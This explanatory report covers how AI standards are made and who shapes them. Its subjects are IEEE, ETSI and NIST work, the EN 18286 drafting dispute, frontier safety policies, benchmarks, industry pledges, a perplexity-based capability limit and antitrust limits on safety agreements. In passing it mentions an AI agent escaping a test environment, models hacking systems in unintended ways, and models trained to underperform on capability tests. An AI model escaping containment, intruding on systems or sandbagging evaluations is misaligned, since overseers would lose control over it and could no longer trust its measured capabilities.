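The IEEE is a professional association of engineers. Individuals or companies, rather than countries, vote on its draft standards. To pass, a draft normally needs 75% of ballots returned and 75% of votes in favour. Much of the IEEE's AI work concerns ethics in engineering. IEEE 7000 describes a process for identifying ethical concerns while designing a system, IEEE 7001 sets out measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, and IEEE 7003 deals with algorithmic bias.

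ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, lets companies join directly and concentrates on security. Its technical specification TS 104 223 (2025) sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems under 13 principles. The requirements cover attacks such as data poisoning, which is tampering with training data to change a model's behaviour. The specification is closer to frontier safety than most committee work because developers have to protect dangerous models from theft and tampering, but it doesn't address whether they should train such models.

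NIST, a government agency, does research, publishes guidance and sends experts to other bodies' committees, but does not put standards to a vote of members. In 2025 it began a pilot project to write preliminary texts, called "zero drafts", with public input and then give them to a standards body as a starting point. The first topics were how to document models and datasets and how to test AI systems.

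A zero draft can save a working group months by giving it a text to start from. It can also give whoever wrote it an advantage, since everyone else has to argue for changes. ISO and the IEC already ask anyone who proposes a project to supply a first draft if they can.

Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's main contact point for AI developers on testing and standards. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It evaluates models for risks to national security, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, which gives it testing experience that most standards committees lack. In early 2026 it asked the public how to secure AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and launched an initiative on standards for their security, identity and ability to work together. Proof of who authorised an agent is a good subject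 for a standard, because systems built by different companies have to recognise it.

### The drafting of EN 18286

Europe ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act, so JTC 21 wrote a European one, EN 18286. The working group's convenor came from Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms in standard setting, so large technology companies did not lead the work.

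A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, then a formal vote by the national members. By autumn 2025 JTC 21 was well behind schedule, and companies faced legal duties without finished standards to guide them. At a meeting on October 14–16, 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed to emergency measures for the AI Act standards. The aim is to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*.

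The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts who were already active to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if its enquiry went well. In that case, the committee would address comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start preparing as soon as the first was published.

Several members of the technical committee objected, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary of the dispute by the law firm CMS. Critics disliked both the smaller drafting group and the shortened procedure, and drafters within the organisations thought the process was likely to seriously harm standardisation.

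CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary. The small group would consolidate drafts that the working groups had already begun, and the working groups could make final comments on each draft before the enquiry. The enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders.

That reply answers the complaint about the small group better than the one about comments. ISO and the IEC also skip the final vote, but only when the text needs no technical changes after the enquiry. Under the European measure, a country could identify a real technical flaw, see the standard pass anyway, and have to wait for the second version to correct it. Meanwhile, companies would build their procedures around the first. But if the standard is late, every company has to interpret the law for itself, and some will do it badly.

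EN 18286 was further along than the six delayed drafts. Its enquiry opened on October 30, 2025, two weeks after the boards met. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on July 12, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). That was ahead of the end-of-year target, but about three years after the Commission's first request. The standard's special legal effect depends on a later decision by the Commission.

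### Who sits in the room

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, investigated JTC 21 for a January 2025 report. It later complained to the Ombudsman that AI standard setting was heavily unbalanced and "dominated by a few large companies". It was particularly concerned about consultants, and wanted them to declare their interests and name the clients they represent.

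The European Commission cites a survey that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to the survey, more than half of the committee's experts were independents or came from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia.

The survey doesn't settle the dispute. The Commission gives no response rate and says it has no official statistics of its own. "Independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, the group the complaint was meant to identify. A head count is also a poor measure of influence. An employee whose company pays for weeks of drafting can shape a text far more than a volunteer who attends one meeting a month, even if the survey counts each once.

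Outsiders cannot easily check either claim. The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing membership lists and minutes widely with the public, but that anyone interested could register with their national body and ask to take part. Even the members' list on the committee's platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, the code of conduct forbids them from revealing, without consent, who else attended or whom those people work for.

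Taking part in standards work is expensive, which makes it less open in practice. Experts may need to follow a project for years, read long drafts, attend meetings and answer hundreds of comments, usually without pay from the standards body. The Commission acknowledges that the length of the process, its cost and a lack of specialist skills make it harder for public-interest groups to contribute. It tries to compensate with grants, averaging €1.37 million a year for the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million. These grants have to cover work on all kinds of standards, including those for toys, machinery and AI.

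The funding gives these groups some influence. The trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, but ECOS mostly monitors the AI work without joining the technical discussions.

The Commission's main defence is that firms have the expertise. Turning a legal duty into a technical specification requires people who have built AI systems, and companies will be the main users of the specification. The Commission also rejects applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider.

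Companies' technical knowledge is a good reason to let them take part, and most critics of the process would probably accept it. It is a much weaker reason for keeping their names secret. A Microsoft engineer's knowledge of testing would be just as useful if the public knew that she worked for Microsoft. Publishing minutes is a harder case because experts might speak less freely, and standards bodies, which earn money by selling their documents, worry about losing control of drafts.

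The European Ombudsman's inquiry lasted 14 months. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the EU's highest court had found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but had not decided whether the same applied to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission believed that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

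The European Ombudsman issued her decision on November 25, 2026, and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews standards in substance before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. But she urged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The Commission may be able to act on them in legislation, since it has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

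### Can committees keep up?

Even a balanced committee could be too slow for frontier AI. A project approved in December 2023, when GPT-4 was among the most capable models, could reach its final approval stage as late as December 2026 and still meet the 36-month limit. A single company can move much faster. Anthropic, for example, revised its scaling policy repeatedly in 2026.

SC 42's 2025 business plan shows the gap. One working group expected to take up data management for AI agents within 12 months, while another hoped to identify possible projects on agents within 36 months. A third listed a "potential AGI related topic" for five years or more ahead, referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The committee expected to work within 36 months on a standard for testing machine-learning systems that stop learning after training,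 and in five years or more on an equivalent for systems that keep learning.

The delay matters less for some subjects than for others. Definitions, record-keeping and quality management change slowly, so a standard that takes three years to write can still be useful when it is finished. A list of questions for testing whether a model can help make a weapon may be out of date within months. Standards bodies could standardise the test method and update the questions separately. ISO and the IEC already have a procedure for standards in the form of databases, which might suit this.

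Committees can also publish some documents more quickly. A technical specification needs an eight-week ballot and approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. A "publicly available specification" also needs an eight-week ballot but only a simple majority, and it can adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published. In principle, SC 42 could publish an industry forum's test method this way within a few months. This would skip the wider enquiry among countries, and the public would have to trust whoever wrote the original.

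AI may speed up some of the drafting. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) describes new guidance on how technical committees may use it. But much of the timetable exists so that national bodies can consult people in their own countries, and a quicker first draft does little to shorten that consultation.

Even if standards bodies worked faster, they would still have to make value judgments. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from each of two groups, with 50 qualified applicants in one group and 20 in the other. A hiring system that makes no mistakes selects 50 and 20, so its error rate is zero for both groups, but its selection rates are 50% and 20%. To make the selection rates equal, it would have to reject qualified people or accept unqualified ones. Engineers can define both measures precisely, but they can't use their technical expertise to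 determine which kind of equality an employer owes its applicants.

JTC 21 faces choices of this sort because the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as physical safety. The European Ombudsman observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems. ANEC and BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) similarly warns that it is no longer clear what legislation must settle and what standards bodies can decide. The two consumer organisations want a system that delegates no lawmaking.

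That may be too strict, since almost any technical detail affects someone's interests. A workable division would be for the legislature, or a regulator answerable to it, to choose the kind of fairness or the acceptable level of risk, and for the committee to specify how to measure it. The Commission's review only partly achieves this. The Commission can reject a standard that fails to meet the law's requirements, but it says it has no power to interfere in the technical content of one that meets them. Where the law is vague about how much risk is acceptable, the committee's answer can become the rule by default.

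## How AI companies turn their own practices into shared norms

A safety practice can spread through the AI industry without a committee draft or a national vote. Typically, one company publishes what it does and competitors copy it. A forum or research group then describes what their versions have in common, and governments ask other companies to pledge the same thing. This is much faster than going through a committee, but nobody has to define the practice exactly, so a company can adopt the norm and keep its own version of it.

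### From one policy to twelve

Frontier safety policies spread from one company to others. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Only a few companies had one in May 2024, when sixteen pledged at the Seoul summit to write their own and publish them before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's first comparison of the policies, in August 2024, covered three. By December 2025 METR had twelve to compare, most of them published after the Seoul pledge. By its count, at least eight of the twenty companies that had joined the pledge by then still had no published policy. The pledge probably helped the policies spread, but European rules were also on the way, so it's hard to say how much.

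METR sorted the contents of the twelve policies into nine elements.

| Element | Policies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 12 | None |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
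| A schedule for evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Six policies have all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. Cohere's policy has four of them.

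Companies agree most on the safety commitments least likely to delay a release. All twelve companies promise safeguards and some form of oversight, but a third set no conditions for halting development, and five don't commit to tests designed to avoid underestimating what a model can do. Weight security is an exception, because it is expensive but nearly all of them commit to it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model, so a company would want to protect them even if it didn't care about safety.

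The counts also make the policies look more alike than they are. METR counts both xAI and OpenAI as having thresholds, but xAI's policy outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", whereas OpenAI's policy rules out deploying a "High" model without sufficient safeguards. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while the science is young, but xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, rely heavily on benchmark scores. An outsider can check a score more easily than a judgement, but the benchmark may go out of date or measure the wrong thing.

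Eleven of the twelve companies list biological or chemical weapons among the dangers they cover. The exception, Cohere, sells mainly to businesses and concentrates on harms such as malware, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. Nearly all list cyberattacks. Only six list AI that automates AI research, which could make progress too fast for anyone to manage. Only Google DeepMind names misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, though Naver and xAI list "loss of control". The companies have largely converged on the danger of people misusing AI, but much less on the danger of AI systems acting on their own.

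Shared norms can also weaken when one company changes its policy. Two months after METR counted Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, Anthropic narrowed its commitment to pause. Other companies could now cite that change as a reason not to promise a pause, even if they had once cited Anthropic's policy as a reason to promise one.

### What the Frontier Model Forum adds

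Companies can imitate each other's safety practices more effectively when they discuss them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, to do this. When it later announced that Amazon and Meta had joined, the Forum said that members must show that they develop or deploy frontier models and have a record of building safety measures into them during development. The first condition excludes most companies that only use AI, as well as the people AI affects.

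The Forum's website lists five workstreams. Three deal with the dangers of AI in biology, cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, one with the security of AI systems, and one with frontier safety policies. The Forum also publishes technical reports and shorter issue briefs, comments on government proposals, and runs an AI Safety Fund. Its members share information about risks and how to test for them. For example, if one company finds that a weak prompt made its model look safer than it was in a biology test, the others can avoid the same mistake without waiting for a public report.

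All of this is advice. The Forum has influence over whom it admits, but it can't order a member to run a test, delay a release or pay a fine. Agreements among its members also don't bind anyone else, including the Chinese companies whose downloadable models are among the strongest available. The Forum may find it awkward to criticise members who fall short, because it depends on their cooperation and has more reason to describe the practices they share. METR, which is not an association of developers, can publish a list of which companies lack which safeguards.

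At a February 2026 panel transcribed in dig.watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, said that developers had begun to converge on best practices, and that these now needed to "graduate into actual formal standards". He sees a collective-action problem that an open and credible process could help solve by giving all companies the same rules. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said that her company had invested little in standards work but now treated it as a top priority, because regulators had already referred to standards that did not yet exist.

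Etienne Chaponniere of the chipmaker Qualcomm explained on the same panel why the informal route has been so important for safety. A phone has to follow telecommunications standards or it won't connect, so the standard must come before the product. An AI model works without a safety standard, so companies release products first and comply later, if a standard appears. In the meantime, the only common reference is whatever the companies have published.

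Meserole expects standards for processes to last longer than particular tests, which need regular updates. The Forum is not a liaison of SC 42, so it has to work through other organisations to turn either into an international standard.

### How a benchmark becomes a reference point

A shared test can become a norm even if companies never agree on a policy. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, released a benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. It measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers to prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Each system receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

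Rebecca Weiss, the director of MLCommons, told the February panel that such a benchmark needs a taxonomy that lists and defines the hazards, a dataset of prompts, and an evaluator that decides whether each answer is acceptable. MLCommons also supplies tools that let engineers run the test during development. Each part involves decisions that a company would otherwise make for itself. If the taxonomy leaves out a hazard, a system can score well and still be dangerous in that respect.

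Weiss considers uncertainty the main technical difficulty. Suppose, for example, that a chatbot gives 10 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts, a measured rate of 1%. If the prompts are a random sample, its true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so a competitor that scored 1.5% might be just as safe. With 10,000 prompts and 100 unsafe answers, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Both ranges hold only if the test prompts resemble the ones real users will send, and a larger test doesn't ensure that.

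AILuminate's middle grades depend on how a system compares with a reference system. This makes grades easier to understand than percentages, but the choice of reference system affects what counts as good. The same chatbot, giving unsafe answers 2% of the time, would look average against a reference system with a 2% rate and twice as bad as average against one with a 1% rate.

A test like this can gain influence through purely commercial decisions. A developer advertises its grade, its competitors publish theirs, and a bank choosing a chatbot asks every supplier for one. A supplier without a grade then has to explain why, although no law requires it to take the test. The panel repeatedly discussed how good is "good enough". Weiss thinks this should be decided by broad consensus because sectors tolerate different amounts of risk.

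MLCommons is a liaison with SC 42, so it has a way to turn a benchmark into a formal standard. But its AILuminate benchmark covers only part of frontier safety. It tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests in a chat, not whether the model is able to help with them or whether an agent behaves safely when nobody has asked it for anything dangerous.

### Pledges to governments and a king

Governments can help a practice spread faster by asking companies to commit to it publicly. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). In the White House's announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the companies committed to internal and external security testing of their systems before release,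 partly by independent experts. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders, and make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, according to Crowell's *Private sector helps lead the way*.

These promises describe activities but don't specify how well companies must do them. A company could hire two experts for a day or twenty for three months, and either would count as outside testing. Tim Fist (2023), a fellow at the think tank CNAS, objected within days of the announcement that, especially in security, doing something on paper is very different from doing it well enough to reduce the risk.

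The Seoul pledge of 2024 improved on this in one respect, because it required companies to publish a policy. Anyone can check whether a company has done so and compare the policy with the company's later behaviour.

The next American pledge came from the industry itself. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and he circulated a draft before the chief executives met President Trump for lunch on September 29, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. The resulting Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is one page long. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos,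 were at the lunch, but neither company signed.

The signatories agreed on four steps:

1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work.
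3. An independent external auditor assesses them as well.
4. A committee of the company's board reviews the reports of both.

A recent breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, prompted the part of the industry's joint pledge about hacking. The breach had alarmed the public, and OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over it. Most company policies had barely mentioned this danger in 2025, but a year later it appeared in the pledge's first point.

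But the accord also says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The companies agreed to have controls, but each can choose its own. The accord resembles a management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 in this respect, though it is far shorter and no standards body backs it.

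Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. But the agreement's text leaves open the possibility that its steps could become law over time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

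The accord originally had no timetable, but on December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on one. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

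These dates make the pledge easier to check, but they mostly concern when work starts. Nothing fixes when the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, even if the audit took three years. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* that the parties also haven't fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor. Until they do, two auditors could examine different things and both report that the controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the related question of who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit if the companies had to use accredited auditors, but the question is fair.

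Britain's contribution is much more general. King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions of international affairs, then led confidential talks. On December 4 it published ten Dumfries House Principles, which include human accountability, prudence at the frontier of AI, and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. Developers should make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design", a phrase LaCasse quotes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

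It isn't clear which companies have committed to the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says participants from these companies and Amazon contributed to the principles, which is a weaker claim. The foundation also says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The principles carry no penalties, though Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) suggests that critics could later quote them back at the companies.

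| Pledge | Companies | What an outsider could check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 7 | Whether a company reports outside testing before a release | How much testing is enough |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Whether a company has published a policy, and what is in it | Where each company sets its thresholds |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | 6 | Whether a company has a team and an auditor by the deadline, if it discloses them | What the controls must achieve and when audits must finish |
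| Dumfries House, December 2026 | At least 6 took part | Very little | How to apply the principles to any particular model |

The Seoul pledge is the easiest to check because what the companies promised is public. The Joint Commitment could be more useful, since an auditor with access to a company's systems can learn things that aren't in any published policy. That depends on how much the auditors see and whether they can report bad news, and the four steps don't guarantee either. None of the four pledges gives a number that a model must reach or stay below.

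### The dispute over perplexity

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki called for industry-wide limits on AI development in November 2026, with a measure called perplexity as the shared metric. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. A company would have to demonstrate that its safeguards are sufficient before going beyond each limit.

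Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The score depends on the probabilities, p, that it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the four tokens of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that no company's model may go below.

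Perplexity appeals to developers because they can calculate it with little compute while a model is still in training, before the model can do any damage. It also falls fairly smoothly as models grow. Exam scores are less steady, because models can go from failing an exam to passing it within a single generation, after which the exam is useless for comparing stronger models.

Some of the difficulties have technical solutions. For example, companies split text into tokens differently. If another model gave the same passage the same overall probability of 1/256 but divided it into eight tokens, its perplexity would be 2, even though it predicted the passage equally well. Calculating the score per character would correct for this.

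Choosing the text is harder. Suppose the industry agrees that no model may go below a perplexity of 3 without new safeguards. Lab A's model has a perplexity of 4 on ordinary prose and 2 on computer code, while Lab B's has 2 on prose and 4 on code.

| Test text | Lab A | Lab B | Who has passed the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters prose, one-quarter code | 3.4 | 2.4 | Lab B |
| Half prose, half code | 2.8 | 2.8 | Both |
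| One-quarter prose, three-quarters code | 2.4 | 3.4 | Lab A |

No formula can determine the right mixture. A government most worried about cyberattacks might want a lot of code in the test, while one worried about manipulation might want more conversation. Each lab would have a commercial reason to prefer the mixture that stopped the other lab.

Even if everyone agreed on the text, perplexity would miss much of what a modern model can do, because predicting text is only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for completing tasks. Two models could have the same perplexity after the first stage, but one developer might release its model as a simple chatbot while the other uses reinforcement learning to turn its model into an expert hacker. A limit applied after the first stage would treat both models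 alike. If the finished models were tested instead, a developer could make its model look less capable by training it to predict ordinary text badly while keeping its skill at the tasks customers pay for.

A limit based on what models can do would avoid some of this. The companies might agree, for example, not to exceed a certain score on long software projects or biology tasks without stronger safeguards. But developers can game those tests too, by training a model to underperform on them, and someone would have to choose the tasks and keep replacing them.

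The two approaches also reflect different fears. Tests of particular tasks suit someone who worries about particular harms. If a company can show that its safeguards prevent bioweapons and cyberattacks, it has no obvious reason to stop making its models more intelligent. Altman and Brockman are worried about intelligence itself. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI could be a problem, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A general measure, even a crude one, makes sense for that fear. But if the measure is perplexity, human performance can't serve as the limit, because language models already predict text better than people do. The companies would still have to decide how much better is too much.

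They would also have to decide when to raise the limit. OpenAI suggests that limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes is probably right if each company judges its own safeguards. But the criticism seems too harsh if an independent body has to be convinced before a limit is raised, because even a temporary limit could then delay a dangerous model for a long time.

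So far OpenAI has made its case in public. To set a numerical limit, it would have to agree with its competitors on how good their products may become, and competition authorities usually try to prevent that kind of agreement.

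## What competition law lets rival companies agree on

A safety agreement between competitors can be illegal in the United States even if every company signs it in good faith. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition (or "antitrust") law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Companies that promise each other to delay their models might break this rule, but a company that delays a model on its own does not, because it has made no agreement.

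Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds under the per se rule, without weighing the effects, because those kinds almost always harm competition. Price-fixing is one of these, and an agreement to limit output usually is too, as Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

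Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. An engineers' association banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could still argue that a standard makes the market work better by helping customers compare products, but they would have much more trouble arguing that competition itself is too dangerous.

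Losing such a case is expensive because plaintiffs can usually collect three times their losses. If an agreement cost 10 million subscribers $10 each, the companies could owe $300 million. Customers and state governments can sue even if federal officials approve of the agreement.

### Two lawsuits over safety standards

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), McDonnell & Miller had misused a safety code against a smaller rival, Hydrolevel. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. Hydrolevel sold a version with a time delay and won an important customer from the larger company in 1971.

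One of McDonnell & Miller's vice-presidents was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the society's boiler code, which most states had adopted. He and a colleague met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking the society about time delays. The society's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted the reply. The reply, sent on the society's letterhead, implied that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller then used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

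The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the society was liable, even though the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it. Its volunteers had seemed to outsiders to be acting with its authority, and it was well placed to prevent such abuse.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote on whether the National Fire Protection Association should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in its electrical code. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, had proposed the change. An expert panel approved it, but it also needed a majority at the association's 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest US producer of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. Their leaders directed the recruits with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

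Allied had broken none of the association's rules, and the jury found that it acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. Allied argued that because governments routinely adopted the code, its campaign was like lobbying, which antitrust law protects. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. A company may present its safety evidence to a standards body as forcefully as it likes, but it risks liability if it packs the body with voters who share its financial interest.

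If an employee of a leading AI developer decides whether a start-up's model meets a safety standard, the standards body could be liable for a biased answer. It would be safer for the body to have people without a stake in the product interpret the standard, and to publish both the question and the answer.

### What the 2004 Act protects

After *Hydrolevel*, a standards body could face ruinous damages for something its volunteers did. Congress reduced this risk with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a standards body's development of standards. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting the work, it is liable for at most actual damages, not triple damages, for the work it described.

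The Act does not protect the companies on the committee from triple damages. If a rigged standard costs a rival $10 million, a standards body that gave notice would owe at most that amount, while a company that rigged the vote could owe $30 million. This difference makes some sense, because the companies have the stronger motive to cheat.

To qualify, a body needs open participation, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals procedure and consensus. An invitation-only group such as the Frontier Model Forum would struggle to meet these conditions. The Act does not protect agreements on prices or on dividing up a market. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, which calls antitrust the central legal limit on self-regulation, recommends similar procedures and careful limits on what companies share.

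### Four agreements AI developers might make

**Sharing incident reports** is usually lawful if the reports keep to technical facts. Every developer benefits from learning that an AI agent escaped a test environment through a flaw in a common software tool. But if the incident delayed a model and the report gives the new launch date, competitors can use it to time their own releases. The Justice Department recently settled a case against Agri Stats, which collected data from meat producers. The company allegedly gave the producers sensitive information that helped them raise prices and reduce output, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank.

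It helps if an independent body collects the reports, removes commercial details and shares the lessons with small developers too. US agencies once offered a "safety zone" for exchanges of price and wage data if a third party ran the exchange, the data was more than three months old, and there were at least five contributors, none supplying more than a quarter of the data. The agencies have since withdrawn it, and an industry with so few leading companies would have had trouble meeting its conditions.

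Companies are often more cautious than the law probably requires. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum has testified about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that the Forum's members had discussed how to identify distillation but, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it.

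**Adopting a common pre-release test.** Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to an agreement to run the same test and publish the results, since each company could still decide when to release its model. Open participation and a sound technical basis would help the companies defend the agreement. They would face more legal risk if they also promised each other not to release a model that failed, because that promise limits output.

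A test can also be unfairly expensive. A $20 million test would take 0.1% of the budget of a company spending $20 billion on AI, but 10% of the budget of a start-up with $200 million. The start-up would have a stronger complaint if a cheaper test worked equally well.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that fear of regulatory scrutiny may explain this. Testing models before release would be more useful for safety, but each company would learn more about its rival's next product.

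**Refusing to deal with uncertified developers.** An agreement among cloud providers to serve only certified developers could be very effective, because a company can't train a large model without computing power. For the same reason, the agreement could destroy a competitor. Some cloud providers also develop models, so they would cut off their own rivals.

The closest precedent is *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A gas industry association refused to approve a company's burner, and its members, including utilities, refused to supply gas for it. The company claimed the association's tests were not objective. The Supreme Court held that such a joint refusal, if proved, was illegal per se. The Court has since reserved the per se rule mainly for boycotts by groups with market power or control of something competitors need. The large cloud providers could well be such a group.

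Clear criteria, independent testing and a right of appeal would make certification easier to defend. Letting each cloud provider decide separately whether to require a certificate would be legally safer still. A provider that requires one on its own has made no agreement with its competitors, though it may lose customers to them.

**Jointly slowing or capping development** carries the greatest legal risk because it most resembles an ordinary output restriction. Companies would run this risk if they agreed to obey OpenAI's proposed limit on how capable models may become.

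The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead analyses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a dangerous-capability test stops work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but little prevents a competitor from carrying on. A formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. A middle version, in which each company separately hires the same auditor to run the tests and trigger pauses, is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

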